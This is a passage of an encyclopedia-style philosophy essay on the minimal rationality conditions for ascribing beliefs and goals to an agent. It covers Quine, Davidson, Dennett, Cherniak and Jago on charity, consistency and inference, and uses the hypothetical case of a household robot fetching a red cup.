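# Minimal rationality conditions for attributing beliefs and goals to an agent

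## What is it to interpret an agent?

In the philosophy of mind, a minimal rationality condition is a requirement that something must meet to have beliefs and goals at all. Such conditions are much weaker than the standards of ideal rationality, since people who contradict themselves, reason badly and act against their own better judgement still have beliefs and goals. There does seem to be a limit, though. If nothing a creature does makes sense in light of anything it might believe or want, it is hard to see what it would mean to say that it has beliefs and goals. Philosophers disagree about where that limit lies. Many have approached the question through interpretation, which means working out what an agent thinks from its behaviour and circumstances. They ask what an interpreter must assume before she can begin.

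### Beliefs, desires and the actions they explain

To believe something is to take it to be so, and to desire something is to want it to be so. A goal is a desire that guides what the agent does. Philosophers call these states, along with hopes, fears, intentions and doubts, propositional attitudes. Kirk Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, distinguishes the content of an attitude (what the agent believes or wants) from its mode (whether she believes it, wants it or fears it). A patient who believes that she will get well and also wants to get well has two attitudes with the same content but different modes. One content can logically support another or rule it out, so a set of beliefs, unlike a set of headaches, can be irrational.

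We usually explain an action by pairing a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. Often we mention only one of them. When we say "He stepped on the brakes to stop the car", we leave the listener to infer the driver's belief that braking stops cars.

If an agent wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then that action is reasonable for her. This holds for any action and any outcome, so every action fits as many belief-desire pairs as there are outcomes to want. A woman who opens a window may want fresh air, or to signal to a neighbour, or to warm the room, if she wrongly believes that it is hotter outside. Watching her for longer helps, but an interpreter who is free to adjust both the beliefs and the desires can make them fit each new observation.

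Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) uses his definitions to ask whether AI agents have beliefs. An agent desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would generally make P true if her beliefs were correct. She believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if P and the rest of her beliefs were correct. An interpreter therefore has to settle beliefs and desires together, and needs some restriction on which combinations to allow. The usual candidate is that the agent is, to some degree, rational.

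### Starting from nothing

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a field linguist trying to translate a language nobody has ever translated, with only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings as evidence. He called this task radical translation. In his example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess.

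To test the guess, she has to ask questions, because speakers will not volunteer every sentence they would accept. So she first needs to learn their words for "yes" and "no". If she repeats a speaker's own statements back to him, the word he usually answers with is probably "yes". Then she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations, with and without rabbits, and checks whether the speaker agrees in just the situations where she would agree to "Rabbit?".

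Next she looks for the logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence that speakers accept gives one that they reject, and vice versa. An expression means "and" if speakers accept the compound exactly when they accept each of its parts. Suppose her translation manual renders some sentence as "p and not p", and speakers accept that sentence. They must then accept both p and not-p, according to the test for "and". But the test for "not" implies that anyone who accepts p rejects not-p, so they would have to both accept and reject not-p. She should conclude that she has mistranslated "and", "not", or something in p.

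Quine generalised this into a maxim that if a translation makes people assert something glaringly false, we should suspect the translation. Ludwig treats this maxim as the origin of later principles of its kind. It also applies to speakers of our own language, as when a friend answers a question with "yes and no" and we assume that she takes the question in two senses. A critic could say that Quine built his result into his tests for the logical words. In a way he did, but he replied by asking what better tests anyone could propose. He framed the tests only for short sentences, because people get muddled by long ones and the linguist can attribute a deviation to confusion. His argument therefore counts against attributing blatant contradictions to people, but leaves plenty of room for attributing hidden ones.

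Donald Davidson, who took Quine as his mentor, changed the interpreter's task from matching foreign sentences with her own to stating the conditions in the world under which the foreign sentences are true. He called this radical interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her reasoning in three stages. First, she observes that a speaker holds "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, when he can see a rabbit. From many such observations, she infers that speakers of his language hold the sentence true when and only when they can see a rabbit. She then concludes that the sentence *is* true when and only when the speaker can see a rabbit.

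The move from "holds true" to "is true" needs an assumption, because what a person holds true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls it a "vector of two forces". His example is a companion who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for ketches and has made no mistake about the boat.

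The same choice arises at every sentence of a wholly unknown language. The interpreter could work out what the speaker's words meant if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew what his words meant, but she knows neither. Davidson proposes that she start by assuming the speaker is mostly right. She assigns each sentence a condition that, as far as she can tell, obtains when the speaker holds the sentence true, and then makes exceptions for mistakes she can explain. "Charity is forced on us," Davidson wrote, because the interpreter cannot identify anything as a mistake until she has some such scheme. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, also holds that charity is not optional.

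### Predicting a system by treating it as rational

Quine and Davidson both start from speech, but Daniel Dennett's method doesn't require it, so it also applies to animals and machines. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can take the physical stance and work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance and assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants.

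Dennett gives rules for each step. The interpreter ascribes to the agent all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special history, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks that there is a snake on the barstool rightly thinks that he is in a bar, that the barstool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the interpreter begins with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others, and adds whatever the agent thinks will serve them. The interpreter also starts by supposing that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradictory pair, and weakens these assumptions as the facts require. Christopher Cherniak's work on minimal rationality examines how far they can be weakened. Dennett leaves the matter open, and admits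 that his method does not clearly settle what people believe when they seem to hold contradictory beliefs.

The method has an obvious weakness, which Dennett himself points out. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance adds no predictive power. It adds a great deal when we predict a chess opponent's move, because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. This is a reasonable answer to the problem that belief-desire pairs are easy to invent, since it rules out explanations that only ever fit after the event, but it does not guarantee that a single interpretation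 will predict best.

### The two halves of charity

The assumptions in these methods are known as the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should find the agent largely consistent and largely right. Davidson later split this rule into the principles of coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the agent's attitudes largely rational in relation to one another, and correspondence requires her to find its beliefs largely true, especially those about its immediate surroundings.

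Coherence and correspondence need separate arguments. Ludwig bases coherence on reflection about what an agent is. If we cannot make sense of a thing's movements in the light of some beliefs and desires, supposing that it has any serves no purpose. The case for correspondence is weaker. Davidson argues, roughly, that language is by nature a means of communication, so any speaker must be open to correct interpretation on public evidence. He adds that such interpretation is possible only if speakers are mostly right about their surroundings. Ludwig objects to the first step. For language to serve communication, it seems enough that speakers who already share a good deal can understand one another. Davidson needs the far stronger claim that every possible interpreter could interpret every speaker in any circumstances.

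Coherent beliefs can be false, as in Descartes's thought experiment about an evil demon who feeds a person false experiences. The victim may reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything around him, yet most people's first reaction is that he certainly has beliefs. Partly for such reasons, some philosophers prefer a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter aims to make the agent intelligible rather than right. She should therefore ascribe a false belief whenever one would expect someone in the agent's position to have it.

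### Evidence of attitudes, or part of having them

An interpreter who assumes that an agent is rational could be relying on either of two claims. The evidential claim is that rational behaviour is a sign of beliefs and desires, as a rash is a sign of measles. The constitutive claim is that being largely rational is part of having beliefs and desires, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. The constitutive claim rules out a mind full of beliefs in no rational order, while the evidential claim alone allows such a mind and implies only that we would have trouble detecting its beliefs.

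Davidson held the constitutive claim. The philosopher Carl Hempel treated an agent's rationality as an empirical assumption we make to predict what it will do. Ludwig sides with Davidson, answering that the empirical assumption is only that the thing is an agent, and that its being largely rational follows from that. In support, he asks us to imagine an agent's attitudes gradually becoming more incoherent. The more incoherent they become, the less clear it is that we are considering an agent at all.

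That observation does not by itself show that rationality is constitutive of belief, because someone who took rationality only as evidence of belief would also lose confidence as the evidence weakened. The constitutive claim also requires that the purpose of talking about beliefs and desires is to make sense of what things do, so that nothing counts as a belief unless it helps to do this. A realist who thinks beliefs are inner states that a good enough brain science could find has no reason to accept this.

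Psychologists have seemed to offer evidence against the constitutive claim. In one well-known task, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side. The right cards are E and 4, but many people turn over E and 5. Ludwig points out that an experimenter can score this as an error only if she already assumes that the subjects understand the instructions, want to follow them, and believe that turning a card shows what is on the back. She therefore attributes a great deal of rationality to them. This reply seems to show that ordinary mistakes do not threaten the constitutive claim. It does not settle how many mistakes would be too many, and Ludwig grants that the word "agent" has no precise cutoff.

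Interpretationism is a bolder doctrine: an agent has exactly those attitudes that the best interpretation of it ascribes. In a careful version from Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, *x* believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would ascribe to *x* the belief that *p*. To keep this from being trivial, the interpreter must not know the agent's attitudes in advance. Interpretationists differ on several points:

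- **Who interprets.** On Byrne's reading, Dennett's ideal interpreter uses our everyday methods without ever slipping up, while Davidson's starts from scratch, like a scientist in an utterly strange land.
- **What explains what.** One can hold that being interpretable as a believer constitutes being one, or only that the two always go together, a distinction that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from William Child. Byrne favours the weaker reading, because the ideal interpreter has beliefs herself and so cannot figure in an account of what belief consists in.
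- **Whether interpretability is enough.** Some add background conditions, so as to exclude thermometers, or a human body that a computer on Mars controls by remote link.
- **Whether beliefs are real.** Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, describe a version on which there are strictly no beliefs, though we cannot do without talk of them. In *True Believers*, Dennett takes a more realist line. Martians who predicted every finger movement of a stockbroker from physics alone would still, he argues, miss a real pattern: countless other movements would have placed the same order.

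David Lewis also wrote about radical interpretation, but he used the interpreter only as a way to ask how the physical facts determine what a person believes and wants. One can accept the constitutive claim about rationality without being an interpretationist. Beliefs might be inner states that count as beliefs only when they cohere in the right way, regardless of how any interpreter would understand them.

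### Formal and substantive conditions

A formal condition constrains how an agent's attitudes relate to one another without naming any particular belief or goal, such as the rule against ascribing both a belief and its denial. A substantive condition constrains which particular beliefs or goals it is reasonable to ascribe. For example, an interpreter should ascribe the belief that there is a rabbit to someone who is looking straight at one, and should ascribe a desire to avoid pain.

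One rough test is to exchange "red" and "blue" throughout everything an agent believes and wants. If the original set of beliefs and wants was consistent, the new set is too, but if the original beliefs about colour were mostly true, the new ones are mostly false.

Charity therefore combines a formal condition, coherence, with a substantive one, correspondence. Correspondence is substantive because an interpreter can use it, together with the facts, to work out which beliefs to ascribe. Dennett's rules also include both kinds, with the ban on contradictory pairs as a formal condition and the list of basic desires as a substantive one. The demon's victim can meet every formal condition and still fail the demand for truth.

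Formal conditions are attractive because they do not require the agent to resemble us. A substantive condition, such as a rule that agents want food and comfort, works well for people and most mammals but may be quite wrong for a machine. However, purely formal conditions give no reason to prefer either of two interpretations that differ only in having "red" and "blue" swapped. How much of an interpretation formal conditions can settle without substantive ones is an open question.

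### A robot and a red cup

In a hypothetical case, a household robot is in the kitchen when its owner asks for the red cup. The robot opens the cupboard, passes over a blue cup and a red bowl, takes out the red cup and puts it on the table. The natural interpretation is that the robot believes the red cup is in the cupboard and wants to bring it to the table. Three formal conditions bear on whether the robot has any such belief. None of them depends on where the cup really is, so a robot that went to an empty oven because it believed the cup was inside could meet all three.

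The first condition is that the robot must not hold contradictory beliefs, such as that the cup is in the cupboard and that it is not. Suppose the robot sets off for the cupboard to fetch the cup and at the same time orders a new one, as if the old one were missing. An interpreter would do better to look for another explanation than to ascribe both beliefs. The robot may be unsure and covering both possibilities, or there may be two red cups. If no such explanation fits and the robot keeps behaving this way, it becomes doubtful that the robot has any belief about where the cup is.

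Predication is ascribing a property to an object, as in thinking that this cup is red. To meet this condition, the robot must treat the cup as an object and redness as a feature that the cup has and other things may have or lack. A machine with a single detector for red-cup-shaped patches, wired to a gripper, might fetch the cup just as reliably, but nothing in it would correspond to the cup as distinct from its colour. If the robot could also bring the red bowl, or kept looking for the same cup after somebody painted it blue, that would be evidence that it meets the condition.

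An agent has conceptual coherence when applying one of its concepts has consequences for applying others. If the robot classes an object as a cup, it should expect the object to hold coffee and should carry it upright when it is full. If the robot labelled cups with perfect accuracy but nothing else it did depended on the label, there would be little reason to credit it with the concept of a cup. Ludwig requires more for the concept of red. He holds that anyone who has it must know that red is a colour, that it belongs to the surfaces of things, that no surface seen from one position is two colours at once, and that things with surfaces take up space. These are particular beliefs, so his requirement is substantive rather than formal. A strictly formal version would require only that the robot's concepts have connections of this sort, without specifying which ones.

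## How consistent must an agent's beliefs be?

Most people hold some beliefs that contradict one another, usually without noticing. It would be much odder to believe an open contradiction, such as that the cup both is and is not in the cupboard. Davidson, quoted in Jackman's *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, thought that "nothing a person could say or do would count as good enough grounds" for ascribing such a belief. If he is right, an agent's beliefs cannot include an open contradiction. Cherniak's work on minimal rationality is mostly about the separate question of how much hidden inconsistency they can contain.

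### Open and hidden contradictions

Davidson allows that a man can believe he is bald and also believe he is not bald, but the man cannot combine these into the belief that he is both bald and not bald. In another example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to expect to fail again. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and the fact that he knows the examiner until he believes he will pass. He may still believe he will fail. Davidson supposes that a boundary in Carlos's mind separates the two beliefs, and that without it Carlos would lose one of them.

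Davidson argues that what makes a belief the belief it is depends on how it connects to other attitudes and to action. Someone who believes that it is about to rain, and wants to stay dry, will tend to take an umbrella. If she also believes that it never rains without pouring, she will expect a downpour. A state with no effects of this sort could hardly be the belief that it is about to rain, so an interpreter can identify a belief only by finding that it relates sensibly to others. Suppose he tries to ascribe to her the belief that it is about to rain and is not about to rain. Whatever showed that she believed one half would also show that she rejected the other. Since no behaviour fits the whole, he has better reason to think that he has misunderstood her than that she believes a contradiction. Quine reasoned similarly about translating "and" and "not", and Davidson extends the point from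 words to thoughts.

The argument has a gap, because its premise is only that beliefs must keep most of their usual relations to one another, while its conclusion is that one particular failure never happens. Davidson says that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality, and that we can understand many strange lapses in an otherwise rational person. An occasional open contradiction might be one of them. Dialetheists, a small school of logicians, hold that some contradictions are true (their favourite example is the sentence "This sentence is false"), and they are otherwise quite easy to interpret. A defender of Davidson can answer that they accept contradictions only about a few rare puzzles, and that nobody could make sense of a person who accepted them about ordinary things like the rain or his own hair. That seems right, but it makes the ban on open contradictions less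 absolute than Davidson's wording suggests.

Hidden contradictions may be much more common than Davidson allows. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a city-state whose people feel morally bound to believe whatever anyone tells them. They have worked out that the world is round, but mischievous tourists have told them it is flat, so they believe both. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. They argue that meat is murder but eat steak tartare when they dine with the tourists. They can act because they have at most one belief of each conflicting pair in mind at a time. O'Brien concludes that we can understand an agent even if its beliefs are not mostly consistent.

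The story makes widespread contradiction imaginable, but we follow it only because these people also have many beliefs that do not conflict. They know, for example, what raincoats are for and that steak is meat. O'Brien also grants that interpretation might fail if they spent too much time paralysed by indecision. The case is good evidence that agents need less consistency than Davidson thought, but much weaker evidence that they need none.

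### None, all or some

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, starts from the fact that we are rather good at predicting what people will do from what they believe and want. In his example, taken from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. While she is in the next room, Watson throws in a smoke bomb and shouts "fire", and she runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would act on these attitudes together. Cherniak asks how rational she must be for such a prediction to work. The possible answers are not at all, perfectly, and somewhere in between.

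Someone who requires no rationality at all might adopt the assent theory, on which an agent believes exactly those statements she would affirm. The theory is simple, and it respects the feeling that each of us is the final authority on what we believe. But it allows any contradiction among an agent's beliefs, and it requires nothing of her inferences, or of her actions apart from saying yes and no. A woman could affirm that the house is on fire, that fire destroys photographs and that she wants above all to save hers, and then do nothing to save them. She would still have all these beliefs on the assent theory, so an observer who knew her beliefs would have no reason to expect her to do one thing rather than another.

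At the other extreme, the ideal agent takes every action that, according to her own beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. Cherniak calls such actions apparently appropriate. To find them all, she would have to draw every conclusion from her beliefs that might help her. Some logicians idealise further and assume deductive closure, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs. Jaakko Hintikka built his logic of knowledge and belief on this assumption. Even a single belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

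Leaving out the useless consequences does not help much. When Cherniak was writing, many mathematicians badly wanted to know whether the axioms of number theory imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. None could tell, yet nobody denied that they believed the axioms. An agent who met the ideal would find most of mathematics trivial.

Checking for consistency is just as hard. Suppose a set of beliefs concerns 138 simple claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. There are 2<sup>138</sup> possible combinations. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years to finish.

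Economists often defend such ideals by comparing them with the laws of ideal gases, which real gases obey closely enough. Cherniak thinks it is often fairer to compare them with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off. People do not come close to solving every problem whose solution would be useful to them. We overlook this because we cannot solve those problems either, so we do not notice the better actions that everyone is missing. A sensible creature would not even try to meet the ideal, because checking its beliefs would take up the time it needs to find food.

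If we can predict what people do from their beliefs, and could not do so on either extreme view, the requirement must lie somewhere in between. This argument by elimination is a strong one, but it leaves a very large space. Cherniak divides the space according to how many inferences each standard requires:

| Inferences the agent must make | Standard | Can people meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every sound inference from its beliefs | Deductive closure | No |
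| Every sound inference that is apparently useful | Ideal rationality | No |
| Every sound inference that is apparently useful and also feasible | Pragmatic rationality | Yes, but they often fall short |
| Some of these | Minimal rationality | Yes |
| None | Assent theory | Yes, trivially |

Cherniak distinguishes pragmatic rationality, a standard for how an agent ought to reason, from minimal rationality, a condition for having beliefs at all. For example, a person who forgetfully misses an easy and useful inference has reasoned less well than she should, but we would still say that she has beliefs. He suspects that ideal standards look plausible partly because philosophers confuse the two.

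### The minimal conditions

Cherniak's minimal general rationality condition is that an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions.

Requiring only that an agent would attempt some of the actions appropriate to its beliefs and desires is much too easy to meet. Given enough time, a creature that moved about at random would do something appropriate to any beliefs and desires ascribed to it. Cherniak therefore adds a requirement of negative rationality, that the agent must also not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The condition also covers what the agent would do in other circumstances. Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, does keep still, but it fails the condition because it would also keep still if somebody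 carried it out to the car park.

The other conditions follow from the general one. An agent that never reasoned from its beliefs could not work out which actions suit them, so Cherniak adds a minimal inference condition, under which the agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. An inference is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, its conclusion would help the agent choose actions that tend to satisfy its desires.

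Cherniak's example is a person who believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. She also believes that she is standing below the dam and would drown if it broke, and she does not want to die. If she never draws even the most useful conclusions from her beliefs, she will not conclude that the dam will break, so her beliefs give her no reason to run. She might run on a whim, but not because of anything she believes. If all her supposed beliefs have as little effect on her actions as these, she fails the general condition, and Cherniak concludes that she has no beliefs. A single lapse would not matter, since many people who do have beliefs have stood in dangerous places without thinking.

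The condition requires an agent to pick out some of the inferences worth making and to succeed in making some of those it attempts. Being good at logic is not enough. A creature that believes *p* and deduces "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", and so on for ever makes no mistakes, but it never deduces anything it could use. An agent can meet the condition without language, because Cherniak counts a young child as making an inference if her beliefs and desires lead her, in the right way, to do something appropriate to them.

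Finally, the minimal consistency condition is that the agent would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. These include explicit inconsistencies, such as believing *p* and believing not-*p*, and tacit ones, as when someone holds both beliefs about the rain and the dam but also believes that the dam will hold. If an agent tolerated unlimited inconsistency, then for any belief we ascribed to it, it might also have an opposing belief and act on that instead. We then couldn't use its beliefs to predict what it would do. Tacit inconsistencies would cause the same problem as explicit ones, so the condition has to cover both.

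Cherniak accuses Davidson of moving from the reasonable claim that an agent must be largely consistent to the claim that it must be perfectly consistent. As evidence, he cites Davidson's doubt that anyone could have cyclic preferences, such as preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The accusation is less fair for beliefs, since Davidson accepts that Carlos can believe both that he will pass and that he will fail.

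### What sets the passing grade

Dennett had already objected to standards of this kind. If we set a minimum below perfection, he asked, "what will guide our choice?" He compared it to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, under which a game with up to, say, three illegal moves would count as legal. If bad players make three illegal moves per game without noticing, we say that they are breaking the rules of chess and getting away with it, not that they are playing a different game with laxer rules. Dennett thought that people who miss the consequences of their beliefs are likewise falling short of the norm for belief, rather than meeting a lower one.

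I think the comparison supports the other side. Players who make three illegal moves by mistake are still playing chess, unlike a toddler who pushes the pieces around the board. It makes sense to ask how many such mistakes a game can contain and still be chess, even though the rules don't set a number.

Cherniak replies that how much a missed inference counts against an agent's having certain beliefs depends on that agent's psychology. Everyone who ascribes beliefs already has a rough theory of which inferences people find easy. Most people can infer from "if it rains, the dam will break" that if the dam holds, it is not raining. Far fewer can make an inference that depends on how several uses of "all" and "some" combine. Missing an easy inference counts against having the beliefs in question, missing a hard one counts less, and missing one that would take longer than the universe will last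 does not count at all. Dennett had written that the more irrationality we find, the weaker our grounds for ascribing any beliefs become. Cherniak answers that a failure need not make a person harder to understand if we can see why she could not have done better.

Memory affects which inferences we can expect of an agent as much as difficulty does. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) adopts a model that psychologists had long used, in which a person can actively think about only some six items at once and everything else lies in long-term memory, filed by subject. She can reason only from beliefs that she has called to mind. If she has in mind both that her trumpet practice always angers the landlord and that she is practising now, she can hardly fail to conclude that she is angering the landlord. But she could easily miss this if she has not brought the two beliefs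 together. Cherniak therefore holds active beliefs to a stricter standard than stored ones.

His most vivid case is Smith, who looks into a petrol tank by the light of a match. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he does not want to die. But he stores the first belief with what he knows about lighting fires and the second with what he knows about seeing in the dark, and he has recalled only the second. He apparently still believes that the match has a flame, because he would not touch its tip. If we denied this, we would have to explain his behavior by saying that he keeps losing the belief and getting it back, which is much less plausible than that he failed to connect two things he knew.

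Such lapses come with having a large memory. Nobody has time to search all her beliefs before each decision, and a random search would rarely find the relevant ones, so she must store related beliefs together in files and search the files most likely to help. Contradictions between beliefs in different files tend to survive, because she can remove them only when she has both beliefs in mind. Cherniak therefore thinks that any creature with this kind of memory must reason better about its active beliefs than about the rest. Like Davidson, he expects contradictory beliefs to last only while something keeps them apart, but Davidson uses this separation to explain self-deception, while Cherniak treats it as a feature of everyone's memory.

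This answers only part of Dennett's complaint, because psychology can show which failures to excuse but not how many other failures an agent can make and still have beliefs. Relying on psychology also risks circularity, since a psychologist must know what her subjects believe before she can measure what they infer. This is a minor problem with people, because many of their beliefs are clear enough to start from.

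### Why one contradiction does not spoil everything

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement whatever. Suppose that a robot believes both that the cup is in the cupboard and that it is not. It could reason as follows:

1. The cup is in the cupboard.
2. So either the cup is in the cupboard or the moon is made of cheese.
3. The cup is not in the cupboard.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

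In classical logic, a contradiction entails every proposition, a principle logicians call explosion. This makes deductive closure even less suitable as a condition on belief. An agent with one hidden contradiction, whose beliefs were closed under deduction, would believe everything, including the denial of everything it believed. An interpreter could not use those beliefs to explain or predict what the agent does. Most of us hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, so closure would make most of us agents of this kind.

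Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, separates what a person believes from what her judgements commit her to. She is committed to what follows from her judgements even if she has not noticed it, which is why we can correct her when she denies it. She believes at least what she judges to be so, and at most what she is committed to. This upper limit would be useless if one contradiction committed her to everything. Jago therefore proposes to model commitment on a logic that is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not entail everything, and relevant, meaning that premises must bear on the conclusion.

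A common way to build a paraconsistent logic is to reject the step to line 4. If the cup somehow both is and is not in the cupboard, line 2 is true because of the cup alone, and adding line 3 gives us no reason to conclude anything about the moon. But we use this form of inference constantly. If my keys are in my coat or my bag, and they are not in my coat, I look in my bag. A logician who rejects the step in general has to explain why it is safe in ordinary cases.

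Weakening the logic does not make ideal rationality attainable. As Jago points out, an agent who believed every consequence that a relevant logic allows would still believe far more than any real agent does. Cherniak's agent has a simpler way to avoid explosion, the derivation of every claim from a contradiction: it makes only some inferences, mostly useful ones. An agent who did reach an absurd conclusion, such as that the moon is made of cheese, would check the beliefs that led to it.

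The preface paradox shows that some inconsistency may even be reasonable. An author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but she writes in the preface that some errors no doubt remain. Her beliefs cannot all be true. Yet if the book makes 300 statements, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5 per cent, so she has good reason to believe that the book contains an error.

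Cherniak considers someone who says that at least one of her beliefs is false, and observes that how absurd this sounds depends on how many beliefs she is talking about. Saying "*p*, and my belief that *p* is false" is absurd, and saying that one of two beliefs is false is hardly better, but saying that there is a mistake somewhere among all her beliefs sounds like common sense. His explanation is that nobody can remember all her beliefs well enough to list them, let alone compare them, so she probably has inconsistent ones already and loses little by admitting to a mistake. This can only be part of the explanation, because an author with a perfect memory who had made sure that her statements were consistent would still have reason to think that she had got a fact wrong somewhere.

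An ideal consistency condition would require the author to withdraw either her apology for the book's errors or some statement in the book, though she has no idea which statement is wrong. The minimal condition lets her keep them all. This does not mean she could reasonably believe both *p* and not-*p*. If her statements are independent, the apology is consistent with any set of them that omits at least one, and conflicts only with all of them taken together.

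### Is "some but not all" too vague?

Read literally, "some" means at least one, and almost anything can perform one appropriate action. Jackman raises a related dilemma for Davidson. If rationality includes everything we ought to do in reasoning, people violate it all the time and still have beliefs. If it includes only what minds are always disposed to do, it is hard to see how a mind could violate it, so it hardly seems to be a norm.

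One could try to replace "some" with a short list of strict rules. Jackman describes fifteen constraints that the philosopher Brian Loar proposed. One is that anyone who believes that neither *p* nor *q* is true does not believe *p* and does not believe *q*. A person with a divided memory could break even this simple rule. She may believe that neither of her brothers smokes and also, in another context, that the younger one needs a new lighter for his cigarettes. Cherniak leaves open whether any inferences are so obvious that every believer must be able to make them.

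Jago tries to specify how many inferences an interpreter should attribute to an agent. He rejects Dennett's advice to assume perfect rationality and then revise downwards, because he finds no principled way to revise. Hintikka's proposal grades agents by how deeply nested a use of "all" and "some" they can handle, but it still credits them with every logical truth that does not contain those words, however long. Jago's interpreter instead starts with what the agent plainly accepts and directly perceives, then adds conclusions one inference at a time. She stops at the smallest number of steps that explains what the agent does. If a man sees black clouds and takes his umbrella, a few steps are enough, and she need not suppose that he believes any theorems.

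An exact limit on the number of inference steps has odd results. An agent may believe *p* and believe that *p* implies *q*, but not believe *q*, because *q* is one step past the limit. Jago compares this to a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange. Any line between the two colours will look arbitrary, but the patches at the ends are still different colours. The limit also depends on which behaviour the interpreter wants to explain, so it is not a fixed threshold for having beliefs.

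Cherniak accepts a vague answer. Someone about to sit on an antique chair benefits from knowing that it is fragile, even if there is no time to find out exactly how much weight it will bear. His conditions still exclude a creature that moves at random, one that makes no useful inferences, and one that never gives up a belief however badly it conflicts with the others. Jackman may be right that minds rarely fail such tests, but the tests can still exclude many things that are not minds.

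Between the extremes, the conditions are only as informative as our knowledge of how the agent thinks. With people, we know a good deal about which inferences are easy and which beliefs are likely to come to mind together. A creature with a very different memory might easily make inferences that are hard for us and miss some that we find obvious. Anyone interpreting it would have to work out how it reasons and what it believes at the same time.

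## Must an agent be able to ascribe properties to objects?

Rules about consistency can treat each belief as a single unit, *p* or *q*, and ignore its structure. But many inferences depend on the parts that beliefs share. If a robot believes that this cup is red, and learns that its owner wants to throw out everything red, it can infer that this cup should be thrown out, because both beliefs involve the concept of red. Some philosophers have concluded that nothing counts as a thinker unless its thoughts have parts that it can recombine. Predication is the simplest case, with one part for the object and one for the property.

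### Reacting to red and thinking that a cup is red

A sorting machine in a tomato-processing plant can react to red, letting red tomatoes through and knocking green ones off the belt. It needs only a sensor that is on when something red is in front of it and off otherwise. It does not have to keep track of any tomato, and if the same tomato came round twice, the machine would react just as it would to two different tomatoes.

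To think that this cup is red, an agent must both pick out the cup and class it as red, and it can get one right and the other wrong. If a red lamp makes a robot mistake a white cup for a red one, the robot is right about which object it is looking at but wrong about the colour. The sorting machine might let a green tomato through under the same lamp, but then we can say only that its sensor was on when it should have been off.

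The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a well-known account of this difference. As Han explains, Strawson held that in a subject-predicate sentence, the subject refers to a particular thing and the predicate characterises it. What he called feature-placing sentences, such as "it is raining here" and "there is snow there", lack this form. They place a feature, typically a general kind of stuff, at some place and time. It makes no sense, for example, to ask what is raining.

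The central question in the first part of Strawson's *Individuals* is how speakers refer to particular things. Much of his answer is that they can identify a thing and recognise it as the same thing when they meet it again. Someone who could only place features, that is, report that a feature is present, might say "cat here" on Monday and again on Tuesday and be right both times, but she could not wonder whether it was the same cat. For that she would need to know what distinguishes one cat from another, and what makes the cat she sees now the one she saw yesterday. Strawson thought that the concept of a cat, unlike the concept of snow, comes with principles for telling instances apart and recognising the same one again.

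He also noticed that properties exclude one another in a way that objects don't. If the cup is red all over, it cannot also be blue all over. But no two objects are such that one must lack every property the other has. This affects what an agent can be inconsistent about. "Red by the door" on Monday and "blue by the door" on Tuesday do not conflict, so an agent that only places features can contradict itself only about what is at a given place and time. An agent that keeps track of objects can contradict itself in more ways. For example, it might believe that the cup in the kitchen has never left the house and that it is the cup its owner took to work.

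The belief that it is raining, one of Strawson's examples, does not ascribe a property to an object, so predication cannot be a condition on every belief. At most, an agent must be *able* to predicate in order to have any beliefs.

### Evans's Generality Constraint

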